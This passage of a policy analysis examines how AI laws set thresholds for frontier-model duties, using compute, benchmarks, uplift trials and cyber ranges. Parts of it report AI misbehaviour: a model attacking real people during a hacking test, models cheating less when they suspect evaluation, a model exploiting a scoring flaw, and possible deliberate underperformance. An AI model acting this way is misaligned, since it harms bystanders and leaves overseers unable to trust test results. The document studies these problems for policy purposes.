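A recent example from cybersecurity supports the general test. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a practice network the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. According to *How good is Mythos?*, it finished all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours. A rule covering the most capable models would have applied to it before anyone knew how well it could hack.

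But developers can make a model especially good at programming, which hacking relies on heavily. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its general score predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test that involved images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues also describe an analysis of nearly the same data in which the second-largest pattern, after general ability, was "Claudiness", the analyst's name for strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics.

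These differences arose in ordinary commercial models built for many uses. Tuning a model only to find and exploit software flaws would presumably produce larger differences. The extra training could be small compared with the original run, and might not raise the model's scores in science or law. The result would be an extreme version of model B in the earlier example, which was best at programming.

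### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

The other way to break the link is to build a capable model that lacks the dangerous ability. A developer can filter the training data, for example by leaving out papers on how viruses become more transmissible, or use *unlearning*, which changes a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an unlearning method called representation misdirection, which interferes with how a model represents dangerous subjects internally. The method lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving general ability. A model treated this way would remain in the EU's stricter class but might fall below a biological threshold.

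This result shows that the high correlations of 2024 came partly from how developers trained their models. A language model trained on most of the internet learns some virology along with everything else, so the two scores rise together. If the leading developers all removed virology from their training data, the correlation would fall, possibly within one generation of models. A regulator could then learn little about the new models from a correlation measured before the change.

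The rule can influence this choice. A hazard-specific coverage trigger rewards a developer for keeping the dangerous ability out of its model, which is what the public would want. The EU's coverage test offers no such reward, although a safer model should have an easier time with the assessments that follow. But a developer might remove only enough knowledge for its model to do badly on the official test. Even if a model scores lower on WMDP, someone may still be able to restore the knowledge with further training, which is the problem that Biden's clause on easy modification addressed.

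### Frontier models trained on less than 10^26 operations

In 2024, training compute predicted dangerous ability about as well as general ability did, but it has looked much worse since. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement as saying that in many cases they used "considerably less". Anthropic had already told Willison (2025) in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

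The figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which California's law also counts. Some of the year's most capable models therefore appear to fall outside that law's duties for frontier models.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. If so, the 10^26 threshold still covers those models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably covers most of the others too, although the statement doesn't rule out that some used less.

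The disclosure also shows that outsiders have difficulty checking how much compute was used to train a model. Nesov had guessed that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and has now lowered that estimate. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The company that trained a model can tell whether it crossed a compute threshold, but a regulator who relied on outside estimates would have put several models on the wrong side of it.

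Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it predicts text, before any reinforcement learning. It reflects improvements in algorithms, which compute does not, but it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Radar Digital notes that the companies measure loss on different data and that the index results came from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little.

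Kaplan argues that a limit on loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of what finished models can do with tests of two named hazards: how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI.

### How fast a fixed threshold loses meaning

Ho and colleagues use a simple equation to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability:

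capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of each family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

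The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50 depending on the model family. The highest figures come from Llama 3.1, and Ho and colleagues trust those least. A second method, which tracks the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, gives about 9. Other estimates are lower. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites a factor of about 3, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between roughly 3 and 4.

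The table shows what these rates would do to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in one year | In two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |

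As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability. At the central estimate of a sixfold improvement a year, an ability that only just takes enough compute to meet California's threshold would take less than the EU's threshold about 15 months later. The Biden administration chose 10^26 operations in October 2023. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations at that time could have been trained three years later with 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. At a threefold rate, the figure would be 3.7 × 10^24.

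Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In one invented example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Gains measured at the frontier may therefore overstate how quickly small developers can catch up. But Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so the compute needed could fall faster than the table suggests for a developer willing to distil.

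The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Sexton cites a projection of 357 by 2030. By then, a fixed threshold could cover many ordinary models and still miss an efficient one that is among the best.

This is a bigger problem for the American state laws than for the EU. Article 51 lets the Commission fall back on judging what a model can do, while California's law has no such alternative for a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The problem still weakens the EU's position in practice, because the Commission has mostly relied on compute too.

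Falling costs also mean that the general test and a hazard-specific trigger would select different models, even if general and dangerous ability were perfectly correlated. The general test compares a model with the best models, while the trigger sets a fixed level of danger. Suppose a frontier model can help a novice make a weapon, and two years later a cheap model can do the same. The cheap model is just as dangerous, so the trigger would cover it, but the general test would not because the best models have improved.

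### The data that would settle it

The evidence supports using general ability as a first filter for large language models trained in the usual way. It costs little to measure, it predicted dangerous knowledge well in 2024, and any such filter would have caught Mythos Preview, which is skilled at hacking. The evidence for making it the *only* way into the stricter class is much weaker. At realistic correlations between general and dangerous ability, it would probably miss a quarter or more of the models that a hazard test would pick, and its worst misses would be specialised or cheaply trained models that nobody was watching. Compute is still useful for telling a developer early that a model may be covered, but a model below the compute threshold can no longer be presumed to be behind the frontier.

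A better answer would need results from the same models on general benchmarks and on practical tests of biological and cyber ability, with their safeguards switched off, and the developers' own compute figures. The sample should include the 30 or so best general models, because correlations across the whole market are weak evidence about differences among the best models. It should also include smaller models that developers have distilled, tuned for hacking or trained on filtered data. The most informative experiment would compare pairs of models that differ in only one of these three ways.

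Researchers could then count how many models both tests select, which is more useful to a regulator than a correlation. A separate hazard trigger would add little to the EU test if 19 of 20 models matched, but if only 12 of 16 did, as in the calculation above, it would add several dangerous models that the EU now has to find by other means. The AI Office could ask providers of general-purpose models for much of this information. The small biological models would be the hardest to include, because the Act probably doesn't count them as general-purpose models.

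## Whether dangerous ability can be measured well enough to trigger duties

A hazard-specific trigger needs a test whose result a developer can roughly foresee and a court can review. Testers mainly use three methods: questions about dangerous subjects, trials that compare how people perform with and without a model's help, and practice computer networks for a model to break into. They differ greatly in cost and in how closely they resemble real harm.

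### Question sets on dangerous knowledge

A multiple-choice test such as WMDP is the easiest kind to run. A program presents the questions and counts the right answers, and anyone with the same questions can repeat the test. Because WMDP has nearly 4,000 questions, chance moves the score by at most about 1.5 percentage points either way.

A low score on a knowledge test is more useful to a regulator than a high one. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject probably can't guide anyone through a project in it, provided that the testers got its best performance. A high score is weaker evidence, because knowledge alone doesn't make a model useful in a laboratory.

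Leading models now score highly on question sets. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology had gone well beyond PhD level by the end of 2025. Question sets can therefore show that weak models are not dangerous, but they do little to show which strong models are.

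Testers keep writing new benchmarks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, which it made with the federal testing centre to help agencies judge the risk from AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). An agency that adopts such a benchmark still has to decide which score should trigger a duty, and it can't work that out from the questions alone.

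### Trials with human participants

An uplift trial directly measures a model's effect on people. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do.

The cheaper kind of trial takes place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on several sets of biology questions and programming tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy improved on every set except a long-form virology test, where novices with and without access scored about the same.

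*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together mimic how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

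Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models lower the success rate.

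If a law had set its threshold at a threefold improvement, models would have crossed it on the computer tasks, where accuracy more than tripled, but the laboratory trial suggests that they would have fallen short on laboratory work. The two trials tested different skills, so their results don't contradict each other. But if the law said only "significant uplift", a court would have to choose which trial to rely on.

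The laboratory result is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than expected and few participants succeeded. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not.

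Time is the main obstacle to using such trials as a legal trigger. This one took eight weeks, and the results came out the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running. A developer can't reasonably repeat the trial before every release, so a court would often have results for a model's predecessor instead of the model itself. Occasional trials are more useful for checking what scores on cheaper tests mean. If novices using a model that scores 80% on a question set do no better in the laboratory than novices without it, 80% is probably too low a threshold.

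### Practice networks for hacking

A *cyber range* is a set of connected computers that testers build for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a range that simulates a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 steps for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

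Such a test suits a legal rule better than an uplift trial does, because it needs no participants, testers can repeat it for each new model, and there is little doubt about whether the model reached the end. Testers can also measure partial progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they group the 32 steps into nine milestones and score a model by how many it reaches.

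The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real target, though, because no staff try to stop the attack and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This separates the models about as clearly as a regulator could want. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from them. The result is also relevant to OpenAI's own High level for cyber ability, which refers to reasonably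 well-defended targets.

A court would want to know whether someone else could reproduce a test result. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) identifies a lack of open, reproducible cyber ranges and offers one that other researchers can use. The drawback of a public range is that developers can train their models on it. If the range stays secret, an independent assessor could check it on the public's behalf. For the classified benchmark in Trump's order, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

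Courts would also need to know how uncertain a score is, which some government testers already report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, gives 95% confidence intervals for how often each model could turn a known flaw into a working attack.

### Why a test can understate ability

Whether a model can carry out an attack depends partly on how much computing the tester lets it use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of smaller hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. AISI keeps the limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On the cyber ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving at that limit. A legal test would have to specify a token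 budget as well as a network, and somebody would have to raise the budget as computing got cheaper.

Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed to complete Cooling Tower. A developer that tested an early version and then kept training could honestly report a result that no longer applied to its current model.

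The results of uplift trials depend partly on how well participants use the model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one. A determined attacker with months to practise might get considerably more help from the same models.

Making a test more realistic can also make it dangerous. AISI had given models internet access during some hacking tests because an attacker would have it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used this access to attempt an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The changes included tighter limits on internet access, which make the tests safer but less like a real attack, so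 they could lower scores. A law that relied on these tests would also have had no up-to-date results during the pause.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting a single weakness. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. It also succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in AISI's smaller set, even with the low token limit. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, the leading models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle.

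The ranges are also becoming outdated quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, and by 1 December two models had solved AISI's hardest range. A particular test written into a statute would probably be out of date before the first case reached a court. Lawmakers would do better to describe the dangerous ability in the statute and let a regulator choose the test.

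A test that every leading model passes can still identify a dangerous ability. If breaking into a certain network is dangerous, it stays dangerous when they can all do it. But the test can no longer show which model needs the strongest safeguards, or when one reaches the next level of danger.

### From a test result to real harm

Even an accurate result measures only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people want to cause the harm, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. Nuclear engineers can often estimate a risk from how frequently parts have failed. AI developers have no such record and mostly rely on qualitative judgement or experts' estimates, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the laboratory trial.

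Experts can badly misjudge how much models help people. Before that trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without models and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of those without models and 5.2% of those with them did.

There is good reason to base a legal trigger on something testers can observe, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network. A court would have much more trouble reviewing a forecast of deaths and injuries, such as the one California's law requires.

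### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives its user when it can. The 96% figure does not show that models recognise capability tests this often, or that they score lower when they do.

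Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from one task. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company did not report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour overall.

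These findings matter most for loss of control, where a trigger might depend on a model's tendencies. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of being tested, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

A model that suspects it is being tested could score lower or higher on a capability test. It could fail on purpose to avoid restrictions, and OpenAI is still studying how to test for this. But a model that thinks a test is harmless may also try harder. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in AISI's hacking test and recreated it in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and it went ahead with the attack. In that case, suspicion made the model more dangerous to test and did not make it look less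 capable.

### Two rules for doubt

A law has to say what happens when a test result is unclear. A *proof rule* imposes a duty once tests show that a model has the dangerous ability. A *rule-out rule* imposes the duty unless tests show that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic followed a rule-out rule when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a certain practice network at least half the time. Four hypothetical models each make ten attempts. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the model's result.

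| Model | Successful attempts | Plausible success rate | Proof rule | Rule-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 of 10 | 56% to 100% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Q | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | None | Safeguards |
| R | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | None | Safeguards |
| S | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | None | None |

The proof rule applies to one model and the rule-out rule applies to three. Q and R have the same scores as the newer and older versions of Mythos Preview, respectively, on The Last Ones. Those scores alone aren't enough to be sure that the newer version was better, because two identical models could easily differ by three successes in ten attempts.

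More testing could settle whether the rules cover R. If it succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, its range would narrow to between 17% and 47%, and neither rule would cover it. Q is harder to settle because even if it succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, the bottom of its range would be just below 50%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, those 100 attempts could use 10 billion tokens.

A proof rule, like a hazard-based coverage trigger, gives developers a reason to test weakly. Under a rule-out rule, they must either produce better evidence or accept the safeguards. But the intervals in the table account only for chance. S might still look safe when it isn't if the tester's budget was too small, so a rule-out rule also needs minimum standards for testing effort.

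In the laboratory trial, the models of mid-2025 changed novices' success rate by an estimated factor of 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, this range would neither prove nor rule out that the models had crossed it. Safeguards would therefore have been required under a rule that applies unless crossing is ruled out, but not under one that applies only once crossing is proven. At a threefold threshold, neither rule would have required safeguards, because the whole range is below three.

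A rule that covers any model whose danger can't be ruled out works badly when the tests are poor. If every leading model gets top marks on the question sets and nobody has run a recent laboratory trial, nobody can rule out danger in any of them, so the rule covers them all. The EU's general test already does nearly the same. Naming the hazard would still help a regulator choose the right safeguard, but it would help little in deciding which models to regulate.

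The better rule depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If a safeguard causes little disruption, as a virology filter does, it makes sense to require it whenever a dangerous capability can't be ruled out. Blocking a model should require proof that it has the capability, or at least any block based on weaker evidence should be short.

### The same standard for benchmarks and compute

General benchmarks have many of the same problems. In a trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, one benchmark may have been too easy for current models, and DeepSeek-R1 scored badly because it ran out of space to answer. Mistral Large scored so close to the cut-off that the EU would need a rule for uncertain results as well as the cut-off itself.

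Scores on general benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task from one such benchmark, with a raised target and a known flaw in the scoring. The model exploited the flaw. A regulator who looked only at the score could have mistaken this for skill.

Compute can be measured more precisely than dangerous ability because the measurement doesn't depend on getting the model to perform well. An agency can specify in writing what counts toward the total. Outsiders have trouble checking the figure, but a court could order the company to produce its records.

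| Measure | When the developer knows the result | Main source of error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, roughly | What to count | The size of the training effort |
| General benchmarks | Within days of having a model | Outgrown tests, poor set-up, cheating | General skill |
| Dangerous-knowledge questions | Within days of having a model | Outgrown tests | Knowledge a user might misuse |
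| Uplift trials | After months | Too few participants, unskilled users | What people can do with the model's help |
| Cyber ranges | Soon after having a model | Token limits, missing defenders | What the model can do to a practice network |

The measures that are easiest to apply are therefore the least direct measures of harm. An exact count of training operations doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's network, while even ten attempts on a good cyber range provide some evidence. It would be unfair to reject hazard tests as imprecise while accepting compute, which precisely measures something else. The EU's compute presumption is in effect already a rule-out rule, since the provider has to argue against it.

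Cyber tests now seem good enough to trigger duties, as long as a regulator can update the test ranges and set a minimum testing budget. In biology, question sets can identify models weak enough to exempt. For stronger models, a law would have to require fairly cheap safeguards unless dangerous ability can be ruled out, because nobody can run a laboratory trial for each release. Tests for loss of control are the least ready. They can reveal bad behaviour, but they can't yet give much assurance that a well-behaved model will stay that way when nobody is testing it.

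## Fixed lists of dangers against a moving frontier

AI models improve so quickly that a rule that selects the right models in its first year can miss them by its third. Once better models appear, a general parity test stops covering older ones that are still dangerous. A fixed list leaves out dangers that lawmakers recognise only after they have written it.

### How a model falls behind without changing

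Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced models. As those improve, a model that was among the most advanced last year may no longer match them, even though its own capabilities haven't changed.

Suppose a regulator scores general ability on an index and counts any model within 10 points of the best score as matching the most advanced. The best score starts at 150 and rises by 15 points a year. An invented model called Kestrel leads the field on its release. Any model that scores 145 or more can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Smaller companies are 30 points, or two years, behind the leaders.

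| Time since Kestrel's release | Best model | Cut-off for parity | Kestrel | Typical new model from a smaller company | Models the general test covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 140 | 150 | 120 | Kestrel |
| One year | 165 | 155 | 150 | 135 | Neither |
| Two years | 180 | 170 | 150 | 150 | Neither |
| Three years | 195 | 185 | 150 | 165 | Neither |

Kestrel falls below the cut-off after eight months. After two years the smaller companies' new models are as capable as Kestrel, and after three they are well above the danger level of 145, but the general test covers none of them. A hazard-specific trigger set at 145 would cover them all.

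The faster the best models improve, the sooner this happens. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. At the earlier pace, Kestrel would have stayed above the cut-off for about 15 months. The cut-off can also jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview. A release like that could push a competitor's model out of the leading group almost immediately.

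Kestrel's developer might not lose its duties straight away. Under Recital 111, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, which the Commission may grant. The bigger gap concerns new models that are as capable as Kestrel but never match the most advanced models of their day.

Older levels of ability should arguably drop out of the rules over time. Unknown dangers are most likely in the newest models, because nobody has experience with what they can do, and a regulator with a small staff can't watch everyone. Society also adapts to some dangers. If banks and hospitals use better models to repair the flaws that Kestrel could find, Kestrel becomes less useful to hackers. Adaptation works much less well against biological weapons, because better models don't make people immune to a virus.

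### What the 10^25 presumption catches

The EU's compute threshold partly offsets the drift because it does not move with the best models. If Kestrel took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the law would presume that it had high-impact capabilities in every row of the table. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute for frontier systems at about six months, which is a factor of 64 in three years. At that rate, if the largest training run is ten times the EU threshold today, it would be 640 times the threshold in three years, and many models between those two levels would no longer be near the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

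This protection weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model matching Kestrel's ability would take 5 × 10^24 operations after one year, half the EU threshold. At a threefold gain, it would take 10^25 after one year and about 3.3 × 10^24 after two. So the presumption would cover new models of that ability for about a year. Developers can also shift computation from training to use, where the EU threshold does not count it. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model tries a problem many times or reasons for longer.

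The other weakness is legal, since the provider can contest the presumption. A company whose model is 45 points behind the leaders would have a strong argument, however dangerous the model was. This argument becomes easier to make as the frontier advances.

Recital 111 says that the threshold should change to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous model now takes less compute. But cheaper hardware makes large training runs more common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) allows updates but has no formula for them, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. Raising it would fit the definition in Article 3(64) better but remove much of the protection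 against models like Kestrel.

A compute threshold can move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would help a regulator plan its staffing. But this threshold would drift just as the general parity test does.

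Americans are having a similar argument about lowering the training compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The investor David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses 10^25, will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). They could both be right, since a fixed threshold covers more harmless models each year and still misses dangerous ones trained with less compute.

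### California's warning about models behind the frontier

California's legislature foresaw part of this problem. In finding (k) of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the legislature wants to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In finding (n), it concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

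Finding (n) is unusually frank for a statute in acknowledging that a model can be dangerous without being among the best. But legislative findings impose no duties, and the Act assigns nobody to decide when "that time" has come.

The Act's yearly review could widen this gap. The Department of Technology must recommend how to keep the definition of a frontier model matched to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If officials do this well, the definition will move up with the best models and exclude the ones that finding (n) describes. The review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of catastrophic risk, so the list of dangers will stay the same until the legislature changes it.

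### Dangers that are missing from the lists

A fixed list does not drift in this way, since help with a nerve agent is on it whether or not better models exist, but it does go out of date. The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. The update came only about seven months after the previous version, which is faster than a legislature can usually revise a list.

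Three dangers show how much the lists differ: harmful manipulation, harm to fundamental rights and automated AI research. "No" in the table means a rule doesn't name the danger, though its broader wording might still cover it.

| Rule or policy | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Harm to fundamental rights | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | All three | Yes, always assessed | Yes, in the definition of systemic risk | Not among the four risks always assessed |
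| Biden's order (revoked) | All three | No | No | No |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Cyberattacks only | No | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | All three | No | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | All three | No | No | No hazard level, but a power to limit the pace of development |
| Anthropic | Weapons, and sabotage by AI systems | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Weapons and cyberattacks | Removed in 2025 | No | Yes |
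| Google DeepMind | All three | Yes, exploratory | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, unlawful discrimination | No |

The entries for NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and develops models, come from METR's December 2025 comparison. According to that comparison, the Canadian developer Cohere also lists illegal discrimination among its risks. Both companies include a danger that better-known developers leave out, so even the industry has no settled list.

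Manipulation is missing from the state laws partly because of how they define harm. A model could run a covert campaign that changed the result of a close election without killing anyone or damaging property. California's definition would exclude that campaign even if investigators could prove every step. The EU's Code would require the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess that danger in advance.

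The EU's test also fits harm to fundamental rights poorly. If thousands of employers use the same model to sort job applications and it ranks women lower, the damage depends mainly on how many employers use it. A mediocre model from three years ago could cause the same harm as a new one. Recital 111 lets the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model, but a test of general ability would not identify such a model.

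The state laws' lists are most clearly out of date on automated AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for this danger, but none of the three laws names it. The laws would cover some possible consequences, such as a model evading control, but not the acceleration of research itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. McCandlish wants regulation to consider how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each training run.

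A general test does not identify these dangers either, though a developer it covers already has to look for new ones.

### Why lawmakers might keep the list short

A company can plan for three clearly described dangers by hiring the right specialists, building tests and finding out before release whether its model poses any of them. If it had to cover twenty dangers, some as vague as "harm to society", it would probably assign fewer staff to each and write many documents about risks that nobody knows how to measure.

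The Frontier Model Forum argues for selecting only some dangers, based on their severity. It considers frontier frameworks especially valuable where a model adds to the risk that existing tools already pose and could severely harm public safety and security. Discrimination and fraud are serious, but courts and regulators have dealt with them for decades under other laws. They have no such experience with a chatbot that can coach someone through making a pathogen.

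A short list also limits what officials can do. If "harmful manipulation" were grounds for blocking a model, a government could use it to block a model whose political answers it disliked. This is a strong argument for keeping the list of intervention triggers short, but a much weaker one against making developers look for other dangers.

### Measuring danger against a moving baseline

Hazard-specific rules also contain relative elements. They may exclude information that is already public, measure uplift against existing tools or let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. At least six developers refer to the competitor baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

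The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes. Suppose that without AI the chance of a successful biological attack is 1% a year, and that a company may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than a fifth. The first model raises it to 1.2%, and the next to 1.44%. After ten such models the chance is 6.2%, though each one passed. If the rule had instead compared each model with a world without AI, the second would have failed.

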